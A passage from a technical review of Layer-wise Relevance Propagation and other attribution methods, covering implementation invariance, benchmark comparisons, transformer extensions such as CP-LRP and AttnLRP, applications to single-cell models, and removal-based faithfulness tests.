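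They conclude that methods which fail this test mislead their users. A defender could reply that the scores are still correct relative to zero, and that only the meaning of zero has changed. That seems right, but few people who normalise their data realise that they are also choosing what a heatmap will compare the input with. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, warn that an all-zero input may not be neutral for the prediction and may lie outside the data.

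Engineers often rescale each column in a table of patients to have a mean of zero. LRP-0 then gives blood pressure no relevance for a patient whose blood pressure is exactly average. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the patient differs from the average, but it doesn't mean that the network could do without the column.

### Networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues propose as an axiom that two networks with the same output for every input should receive the same attributions. They call this implementation invariance. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function, and so does Integrated Gradients. LRP and DeepLIFT work through the hidden units, which can differ. The paper's counterexample is

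$$f = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)).$$

The only difference is whether the network subtracts 1 before or after the inner ReLU. This matters only when $x_1$ is below 1, and both networks then output zero. At (3, 1) both output 1, but the scores can differ:

| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
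| Integrated Gradients from zero | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

So the counterexample applies to LRP-0 only if the denominators leave out the biases. With the biases included, LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input in a ReLU network, so it has the gradient's invariance.

The z+ rule can assign different relevance scores to two networks that compute the same function. For inputs that are never negative, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as either $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or $\text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At (1, 3), both output 1. The z+ rule ignores the subtracted term, so it gives all the relevance to $x_1$ in the first network and to $x_2$ in the second.

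The same thing can happen in a full-sized image classifier. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) modified VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16, in a setting where parts of the image have no connection to the class score. An extra layer brought in signals from those parts and the next layer cancelled them, so the output never changed. The z+ rule followed the positive signals but ignored the negative ones that cancelled them, so nearly all the relevance moved to regions that could not affect the prediction.

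Nobody trains networks with that layer, so the example is little evidence of how often the z+ rule goes wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues worry about ordinary training, which can reach different sets of weights that implement the same function, depending for instance on the random starting point. The explanation would then depend on which set training happened to reach.

Masking an input has exactly the same effect on two networks that compute the same function, even if they calculate it differently. If their LRP relevance scores differ, at least one set of scores is a poor guide to that effect, and so to whether the input should be masked. Different scores are still reasonable if they are meant to describe how each network calculates its answer.

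Methods that satisfy the axiom can still disagree, so it doesn't settle which one to use. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each input half. Neither result depends on the implementation, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

### Comparisons with known equations

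Photographs have no known correct relevance scores to check an attribution method against. Higgs and colleagues created reference scores using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simplified fluid flow and are a standard example of chaos. They trained a small ReLU network to predict the three variables a short time ahead from their current values, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.9999$). Since the equations are known, they could calculate the true derivatives and put these into the formulas for the plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. This gave them three sets of scores that did not depend on the network.

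The comparison covered seven explanation methods and the references at 500 points, with nine scores per point, one for each pairing of an input with an output. The methods fell into three groups: plain gradients; Gradient×Input and the LRP rules; and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. When the scores kept their signs, plain gradients had almost no correlation with the LRP group (between −0.08 and 0.02).

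Within the LRP group, LRP-ε and LRP-γ both had a correlation of 0.95 with Gradient×Input. By the proof, LRP-0 should match Gradient×Input perfectly, and the large ε of 0.1 presumably accounts for much of the gap. The z+ rule's correlation was only 0.68, or 0.50 when Higgs and colleagues ignored the signs. In the maps they show, they applied the z+ rule to just one layer and LRP-ε to the rest, so changing the rule in a single layer of a small network was enough to make the results differ from those of the other LRP methods.

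Each group of methods scored best against the reference built from its own formula. Excluding the z+ rule, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The choice of reference can therefore determine which method does best on a benchmark, so a report that LRP did well or badly against "ground truth" is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced that ground truth.

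The references describe the physics, not the network, so errors in what the network learned may also cause a mismatch. Higgs and colleagues found that the explanations matched the physics least in the stable regions, where the forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without having learned the right dependencies.

This study uses only three inputs and describes itself as a best case. It also describes earlier benchmarks from the geosciences. Mamalakis and colleagues built a synthetic problem whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so that each input's true contribution is known. The results confirmed that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. However, this problem has no interactions between inputs, and interactions cause much of the disagreement in the small network.

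In another study, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures, and changed only the baseline. With a baseline of zero degrees, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the scores explained the warming since then, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. Integrated Gradients and a method based on Shapley values gave almost identical results when they shared a baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

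### How common disagreement is

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement on a larger scale. Sarpong and Commey report that across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This median pools all six methods, so it doesn't show how far LRP in particular differs from the rest. It does suggest that the ranking of inputs often depends a good deal on the method used.

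Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and infer that disagreement is unavoidable. The proof alone doesn't establish this, because methods that fail the same requirement could still agree. In practice, they fail different ones. For example, LRP with the z+ rule is not implementation invariant, while Gradient×Input does not guarantee that its scores add up to the output.

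How much the methods disagree also depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each word contributed almost independently of the others, so the network behaved nearly linearly and all the methods gave equivalent scores. On a recurrent network for the same task, DeepLIFT no longer approximated Integrated Gradients, because the version they tested cannot handle gates that multiply two signals.

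### Maps changed on purpose

A map can also change a great deal while the prediction stays the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that each one's map would match the map of a different picture. A photograph of a dog, for instance, received the map of a cat. They tested six methods, including LRP with the z+ rule, on 100 images each, using VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs changed very little.

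The z+ rule is stable under random noise, so this result shows that such stability gives no protection against someone who searches for a harmful change. Dombrowski and colleagues largely undid the manipulation by replacing the ReLUs with a smoother function when computing the map.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a network can also be altered so that its heatmaps follow any chosen pattern while its class probabilities stay the same on all the data. A supplier could use this to hide a model's reliance on a forbidden feature from an auditor who looked only at heatmaps. Deliberate tampering is less of a concern for an engineer examining a model built in-house.

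### What agreement shows

How much we can trust a result that several attribution methods agree on depends on why they agree. If LRP-0 and Gradient×Input highlight the same watermark in a ReLU network, the second map adds no evidence, because the two methods do the same calculation. If the network also has no biases, agreement between LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline also adds no evidence. Even methods with different formulas can share a zero baseline, and they will then all overlook an input whose value is zero.

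Agreement between LRP-0 and leave-one-out scores is more informative, because the two often differ. If they match for an input, the output's response to that input probably stays about the same between the input's current value and its replacement. A mismatch, as with $x_1$ in the small network, means that the response changes somewhere between those values.

Even then, the agreement covers only removing one input at a time. In the first section's example, where the output stops rising once two inputs add up to 1, Gradient×Input and leave-one-out both gave each input a score of zero. LRP-0 does the same if the network is built from ReLUs. Someone who deleted both inputs because all three methods scored them zero would lose the whole output.

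## How far does LRP carry over to transformers?

The propagation rules described so far work for layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models, also contain layers that compute their weights from the input. LRP needs additional rules for these layers, and the two main proposals can give quite different scores for the same sentence.

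### What attention computes

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Attention layers let the tokens exchange information. They multiply each token's list by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token $j$, the layer compares its query with every token's key, turns the results into weights, and uses these to average the values:

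$$z_{ji} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ji} = \frac{e^{z_{ji}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{z_{ji'}}}, \qquad o_j = \sum_i a_{ji} v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The middle formula is a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

One difficulty is that the attention layer multiplies $a_{ji}$ by $v_i$, and both depend on the input. A product has no natural shares the way a sum such as 5 − 3 does, because setting either factor in 3 × 4 = 12 to zero removes the whole 12. Another difficulty is that the softmax weights sum to 1, so a token can lose influence when a different token's score rises.

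If one query attends to two tokens with values 4 and 0, and their attention scores are 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0, the attention weights are ¾ and ¼ and the output is 3. Gradient×Input assigns 3 to the first token's value, but it also assigns 0.82 each to that token's key and to the query, because both affect the weights. The total is 4.65, more than the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the excess depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the values. In this example the covariance is 0.82, and the excess is twice that. The covariance is rarely zero, since tokens usually attract attention because of what they contain.

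Ali and colleagues find an even larger failure in LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every number in the list barely changes the result, so the Gradient×Input scores add up to almost zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical stabilising constant of 0.000001, only a millionth of the relevance reaches the layer's inputs.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

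Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the troublesome quantities as constants during the backward pass. Their method, now usually called CP-LRP, holds the attention weights fixed, which turns attention into an ordinary linear layer. The proportional rule then applies to each component of the values:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{a_{ji} v_i}{\sum_{i'} a_{ji'} v_{i'}} R(o_j).$$

CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, so queries and keys receive no relevance through attention. It also holds LayerNorm's standard deviation fixed. A programmer implements this by detaching both quantities from the gradient calculation and running Gradient×Input on the rest, which takes no more compute than a normal backward pass.

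Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this leaves out how the network decides where to attend. Their method keeps the same treatment of LayerNorm, which they derive by expanding around zero, but splits the relevance of each product $a_{ji}v_i$ equally between its two factors. It then passes the attention weight's half back through the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion:

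$$R(z_{ji}) = z_{ji}\Big(R(a_{ji}) - a_{ji} \sum_{i'} R(a_{ji'})\Big).$$

Each score is itself a product of a query and a key, so these again get half each. In the example with two tokens, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Value of token 1 | Key of token 1 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.91 |

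AttnLRP loses 1.09 in the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax over $N$ tokens outputs $1/N$ for each even when every score is zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias and belongs to no input.

None of the three methods gives token 2 any relevance, because its value and its score are both zero. But masking token 2 would raise the output by a third, from 3 to 4, because all the attention would then go to token 1.

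The softmax rule has its own weaknesses. Its results again depend on what counts as zero. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the relevance of the scores changes from (0.41, 0) to (0.79, −0.38). The rule also assigns little relevance to the scores when almost all the attention is on one token. If the score of token 1 were 10, its weight would be almost 1 and the query would get a relevance below 0.001, although setting the query to zero would halve the output. In that case, AttnLRP provides hardly more information about the query than CP-LRP does.

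Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and reported that its explanations were more faithful than those of existing methods. AttnLRP also scores units inside the network. To check these scores, they disabled the unit behind the answer "Arctic" and activated others, which changed the answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store". These results were strong in 2024, but newer language models have long since replaced the ones tested, and later work has examined the method's assumptions more closely.

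Comparisons with CP-LRP also need some care. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early code applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the activation functions of the other blocks. A low score for "CP-LRP" may therefore partly reflect the use of ordinary gradients outside the attention blocks.

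### Products of three factors

For a single product, splitting relevance equally between the factors matches the Shapley values with a baseline of zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows that when products are chained, the result depends on the order of multiplication. It uses the example $y = x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the last multiplication gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, and the next step gives 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, then $x_1$ gets 12 instead of 6.

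| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split in one step | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, as some other LRP rules do. Someone who deleted the input with the lowest relevance would choose a different input depending on how the programmer had bracketed the multiplication, even though deleting any of them would reduce the output to zero.

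The paper tested whether this matters on real data by training small attention networks without a softmax on handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Without a softmax, attention is a product of three matrices, so it can be computed in either order with the same trained weights. The two versions computed the same function, with 85% accuracy, but their AttnLRP scores correlated with each other at only 0.79. Those scores correlated with the leave-one-out scores at 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so being independent of the implementation did not make them a good guide to removing pixels.

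In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped this way. The experiment therefore shows that the rule is flawed, but not how much the flaw affects standard models.

### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

The same paper compared both methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. The reviews came from SST, a collection of single sentences, and IMDB, a collection of much longer texts. The experimenters computed the leave-one-out scores by masking single tokens.

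They also ran cumulative removal tests, which delete tokens in order of relevance. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly when the tokens ranked most relevant are deleted first and stay high when those ranked least relevant are deleted first. The last column gives the gap in class score between the two deletion orders.

| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Highest first | Lowest first | Gap |
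|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP tracks leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP on SST and about equally well on IMDB. According to the paper's introduction, CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in the removal tests, but the results show this only on SST, and by a small margin. On IMDB, CP-LRP did better, with the wider gap.

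AttnLRP can be worse at predicting the effect of removing a single word and still do better in a removal test, because the test deletes more and more words together and leave-one-out scores may not reflect such joint effects, as the earlier examples showed. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and either is enough to make it positive, both words get a leave-one-out score of zero, yet a method that ranked them highest would overturn the prediction after two deletions. This effect can be large. In the IMDB rows, ranking by leave-one-out scores gave a gap less than half as wide as either LRP method's, although part of the reason may be that the test removed blocks of 16 tokens, while the scores described single tokens.

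The measures also differ in that a correlation depends on the size of every score in the sentence, while a removal test depends only on their order. AttnLRP's advantage on SST came entirely from its top-ranked words, and CP-LRP was better at identifying words whose removal did little harm.

The right measure for someone editing text depends on the edit. On this evidence, CP-LRP better predicts the effect of deleting one word, but its correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out scores means that it accounts for only about a quarter of their variation. Running the model again without the word is more reliable and takes little compute for a single candidate.

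The paper attributes much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule. It tested this by replacing AttnLRP with CP-LRP in some of BERT's layers. On SST, using CP-LRP in only the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for CP-LRP throughout. A hybrid that kept AttnLRP in the first two layers had a correlation of 0.53 and a gap of 0.95 in the removal test, better than either pure method on both measures. However, the paper tried many combinations, so some would probably look good by chance.

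The explanation fits IMDB less well. Switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first seven raised it to 0.30. The best layers in which to hold attention fixed therefore differed even between two sets of film reviews, and there is little reason to expect a setting tuned on BERT to suit a larger model.

### The relevance of position

Attention ignores word order, so transformers need to encode each token's position separately. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

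*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier LRP methods left the relevance of positional encodings out of the final map. If a component of the input gets 3 from the word and 1 from its position, the proportional rule gives a quarter of its relevance to the position, so a map that shows only the word's share no longer adds up to the output.

Bakish and colleagues' method, PA-LRP, counts both shares. For rotary encoding, it assigns relevance to the rotations in every layer, based on the relevance that AttnLRP gives to the rotated queries and keys. It can't do this on top of CP-LRP, which gives queries and keys no relevance. Bakish and colleagues prove that their propagation rules conserve relevance, but PA-LRP then adds up only the positive contributions, so the published scores need not sum to the output.

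On film reviews with LLaMA 2-7B, PA-LRP raised the area under the model's score curve in one perturbation test to 0.796, from 0.779 with AttnLRP, and reduced an error measure by 14.5%. For the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, the combined method reduced the error by 39%. The 51% reduction reported in the paper's text is for a version that used positional relevance alone. The gains were smaller when LLaMA 3-8B predicted the next word in Wikipedia text, with the area rising from 0.559 to 0.562.

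Results on images were mixed. When the experimenters masked the least relevant patches first on DeiT, a vision transformer, PA-LRP beat AttnLRP in all six comparisons. When they masked the most relevant patches first, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP in three of six. So PA-LRP was better at identifying unimportant patches, but not consistently better at identifying the most important ones.

Positional relevance alone did almost as well as AttnLRP on LLaMA 2-7B, with an area of 0.771. The rotations get their relevance from queries and keys, which also carry the words' content, so the positional scores probably include some of that content. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model makes little use of the words' content.

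Masking a word hides its content and leaves the other words in place, but deleting it also moves every later word to an earlier position. The deleted word's relevance score does not include the effect of that shift.

### Covering more architectures

Most LRP software needs separate code for each type of layer or model. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, replace this code with rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that the deep learning library PyTorch records for computing gradients. That graph doesn't always store the activations LRP needs. For example, it doesn't store the numbers added in an addition, because the gradient doesn't depend on them. When activations are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the division of relevance, searches further back in the graph for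 stored values it can use to rebuild them, and then completes the step.

The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations (99.92%) in 15 models for images, text and sound. This is useful in practice because a new architecture built from the same operations needs no new code. But coverage only means that a rule exists for each operation. For instance, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance at an addition in proportion to absolute size. In a residual connection with branches of 4 and −3, this gives both branches positive relevance, which is the sign problem that Bach and colleagues had warned about. Applying rules one operation at a time also doesn't remove the dependence on the order of multiplication.

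In tests that blurred parts of an image in order of relevance, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on VGG-16, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP package. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, far above Integrated Gradients at 0.10. However, for this test DynamicLRP skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the final multiplication in each attention block, so the equal scores are not evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule.

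DynamicLRP also explained two models that answer questions by finding a passage in a text. The highest-scoring token lay inside the passage the model had chosen in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. This confirms that relevance reaches the right place, but the test is fairly easy because the score being explained is tied to a position in that passage. It provides little evidence about which of the surrounding words led the model to choose that passage.

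*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adapts AttnLRP's softmax expansion for a related method that scores both words and internal components. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B that removed or kept the top-ranked words, the method had the best combined score on all three datasets, although simple attention weights did slightly better on removal alone in two of them. The comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP.

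Their check on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, is more informative about deletion. They compared the scores of all 1,024 heads with activation patching, which replaces a head's activations and measures the change in output. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, though, because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so small errors determined their order. Such scores can identify the few components that matter most, but they are a poor guide to which of two unimportant ones to remove first.

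### Genes instead of words

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) applied LRP to transformers that take the gene activity of single cells as input, in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Cell2Sentence (C2S) adapts a language model to represent a cell as a list of gene names, with the most active gene first. scGPT combines each gene's name with its measured activity. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise cell types from each model's output, then masked genes in order of relevance. Higher numbers mean a wider gap between the results of masking the least relevant genes first and masking the most relevant genes first. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

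| Method | C2S (Pythia-410M) | C2S (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network. LRP was the most faithful method on all three models, but Integrated Gradients came close on the Pythia-410M version of C2S. Neither treatment of attention was best on every model, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the rules separately for each one. A random ranking scored close to zero on every model. Gradient×Input did worse than random on both C2S models, which fits the failures that Ali and colleagues had identified.

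Relevance scores identified known marker genes, which biologists use to tell cell types apart, far better than gene activity did. For subtypes of blood cells, the high-relevance genes matched the known markers more closely when the model's prediction was correct.

Relevance was also heavily concentrated at the start of C2S's lists, where the most active genes appear. Either these genes are informative, or the model may be biased towards early positions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that the pattern alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Deleting an early gene wouldn't be enough either, because every later gene would move up a place.

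Other genes also affect a marker's relevance. The study examined four pairs of closely related cell subtypes, each pair sharing two marker genes. These shared markers had almost no relevance to the choice between the subtypes until their interactions with other genes were included, which made their relevance much larger and often favoured one subtype. A researcher who dropped low-scoring genes could therefore reduce the relevance of the markers that remained.

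The researchers also trained a model to predict how disturbing one gene changes the activity of others. They used simulated cells with 128 genes, so they knew exactly which genes regulated which. One input marked the disturbed gene, and its relevance agreed well with the effect of removing it (rank correlation of 0.81 between their absolute sizes). The relevance of the genes' own activity was a weaker guide to biology. It identified direct regulation somewhat better than chance ($p = 0.001$) but didn't show whether a gene raised or lowered its targets' activity.

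In a more realistic version, they assumed that an analyst knew only which of the six most strongly affected genes were direct targets. LRP scores then did not match the true network significantly better than random networks in which each gene had the same number of connections. In this setting, high relevance can help researchers decide which gene to disturb in a laboratory experiment, but it does not establish that one gene regulates another.

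## Does removing high-scoring inputs change the prediction?

Researchers usually compare the faithfulness of LRP variants by removing inputs in order of relevance and observing how the trained model's output changes with its weights fixed, as in the tests on film reviews and genes above. But they have to replace each removed input with something, and the replacement affects the output as well as the removal.

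### Removing inputs in order

Bach and colleagues used the simplest version, pixel flipping, on images whose pixels have only two possible values. They switched pixels to the other value one at a time, in order of relevance. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs under the name region perturbation:

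1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by relevance.
2. Replace the pixels of the top-ranked square with random values and record the class score.
3. Go on to the next square, leaving the earlier ones replaced.
4. Average the drop in score over all the steps and over many images.

If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the result is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

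where the angle brackets denote the average over images. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, and it is large if the score falls early. Experimenters can also start with the least relevant squares, in which case the score should hold up for as long as possible. Both are deletion tests. An insertion test runs the other way, starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first. Nyiri and Gibaru's experiment, which kept only the top 15% of input values, measured one point on such a curve.

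A hypothetical classifier gives a photograph a "boat" score of 10. This is the sum of 5 from the hull, 3 from the sail, 2 from the water and 0 from the sky. Method A ranks the four regions in that order. Method B wrongly ranks the sky first, followed by the hull, sail and water.

| Order of removal | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
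| A, most relevant first | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| A, least relevant first | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| B, most relevant first | 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| B, least relevant first | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |

A random order gives an average drop of 5, so A does better than chance from both ends of the ranking and B does worse. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, recommend comparing a method with both the best possible order and a random one. Here the best order is A's, but finding the best order for a real image takes a brute-force search. Without it, we can't tell how much a good score could still improve.

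Samek and colleagues ran their test on 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. They replaced up to 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated the process ten times because the replacement values were random. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections, and LRP-ε did slightly better than LRP-αβ with α = 2. The two competing methods, both weak by later standards, were the size of the plain gradient and deconvolution, an early method that passes a signal backwards and discards its negative parts. The comparison did not include Gradient×Input or Integrated Gradients.

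### When the mask itself changes the score

A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data. The network may give it a low score because the horse is gone or because the noise resembles something else.

In the boat example, suppose the experimenter covers each region with a plain grey square. On the hull, sail and water this only removes the region's contribution. In the smooth sky, however, the square's hard edges look like a road sign and lower the "boat" score by 6. Removing the most relevant regions first now gives these curves:

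| Method | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −6 | 7.8 |
| B | 10 | 4 | −1 | −4 | −6 | 9.4 |

B now wins, and A falls just below the random average of 8, although neither the model nor the rankings have changed. B's ranking is correct that a grey square lowers this model's score most when placed in the sky, but it is wrong about what the sky contributed to the original prediction.

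A result from Samek and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar images can distort such comparisons even before anyone masks them. They tested one network, trained on MIT Places, on images from both Places and SUN397. Masking squares chosen by the size of the gradient lowered the score more than masking random squares did on Places images, at least at first, but less on SUN397 images. They attribute this to the SUN397 images lying outside the network's training data, where its gradients are less meaningful.

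Experimenters have tried several replacements for the removed regions. Random values remove all the original information but are conspicuous. Samek and colleagues chose them because they reasoned that a region matters if arbitrary changes to it lower the model's score for the class. Zero or the average colour is simpler but leaves flat patches with sharp borders. Blurring removes texture and keeps local colours, so the result looks more natural, but it may remove very little of the information used by a model that recognises the class by colour. An explanation method can do well with one replacement and badly with another simply because its top-ranked regions contain more texture than colour.

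### Filling gaps from the neighbouring pixels

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, designed a replacement that is harder to detect. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{\text{missing}} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

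If the direct neighbours all have a value of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations depend on each other and the software solves them together. It then adds a little noise, so that a model can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

Rong and colleagues were concerned mainly with tests that retrain the model on masked images, because the shape of a mask can reveal the class. They trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values, and it classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. A model that isn't retrained hasn't learned to classify images by mask shape, but it still has to process unfamiliar patches. Another small network identified almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with the average colour, but was much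 less accurate when the gaps were filled using neighbouring pixels.

The replacement had a large effect on which methods came out best. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods, namely Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three variants of each that combine the maps of many noisy copies. They then correlated the rankings that different versions of the test produced:

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Filled from neighbours |
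|---|---|---|
| Fixed model: most against least relevant first | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Most relevant first: fixed against retrained model | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Least relevant first: fixed against retrained model | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the average colour, how methods ranked when the most relevant pixels were removed first did not predict how they ranked when the least relevant were removed first. Even the correlation of 0.58 leaves considerable disagreement, but some of it may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding relevant ones. Because the fixed and retrained models ranked the methods so similarly, Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds. This similarity justifies a shortcut for ranking attribution methods, but it doesn't mean that a fixed model and a retrained one respond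 in the same way to losing a particular feature.

ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, it works only for images. A column in a table of patients has no neighbours from which to fill it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAD's results still depend on the shape of the mask. Blurring a finished relevance map, or replacing each score with the highest one nearby, made accuracy fall further in most comparisons, which counts as a better result. Yet neither step uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Maps whose high scores form solid blobs seem to do better on the test. LRP-γ and the z+ rule produce smoother maps than gradients do, which may explain part of their lead in removal tests.

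### LRP's scores in later removal tests

In the test mentioned under parameter randomisation, several LRP variants and Guided Backpropagation clearly beat gradient methods on three image classifiers. Binder and colleagues ran it on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. In each image, they replaced the 30 patches with the highest average scores, one after another, with the same patches from a blurred copy. The patches were 8 or 15 pixels across. Thirty of the larger ones cover at most about 13% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so the test concerns only the top of each ranking.

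One LRP variant chooses β separately for each unit. If a unit's positive contributions add up to $P$ and its negative ones to $-N$, the rule sets $\beta = N/(P-N)$, capped at 3. Below the cap, substituting this value into the LRP-αβ formula gives each input a score equal to its contribution divided by $P - N$. This is LRP-0 without a bias in the denominator, so the variant departs from LRP-0 only where $N$ exceeds three quarters of $P$ and the contributions nearly cancel. LRP-0 produces its largest and least stable scores at those units.

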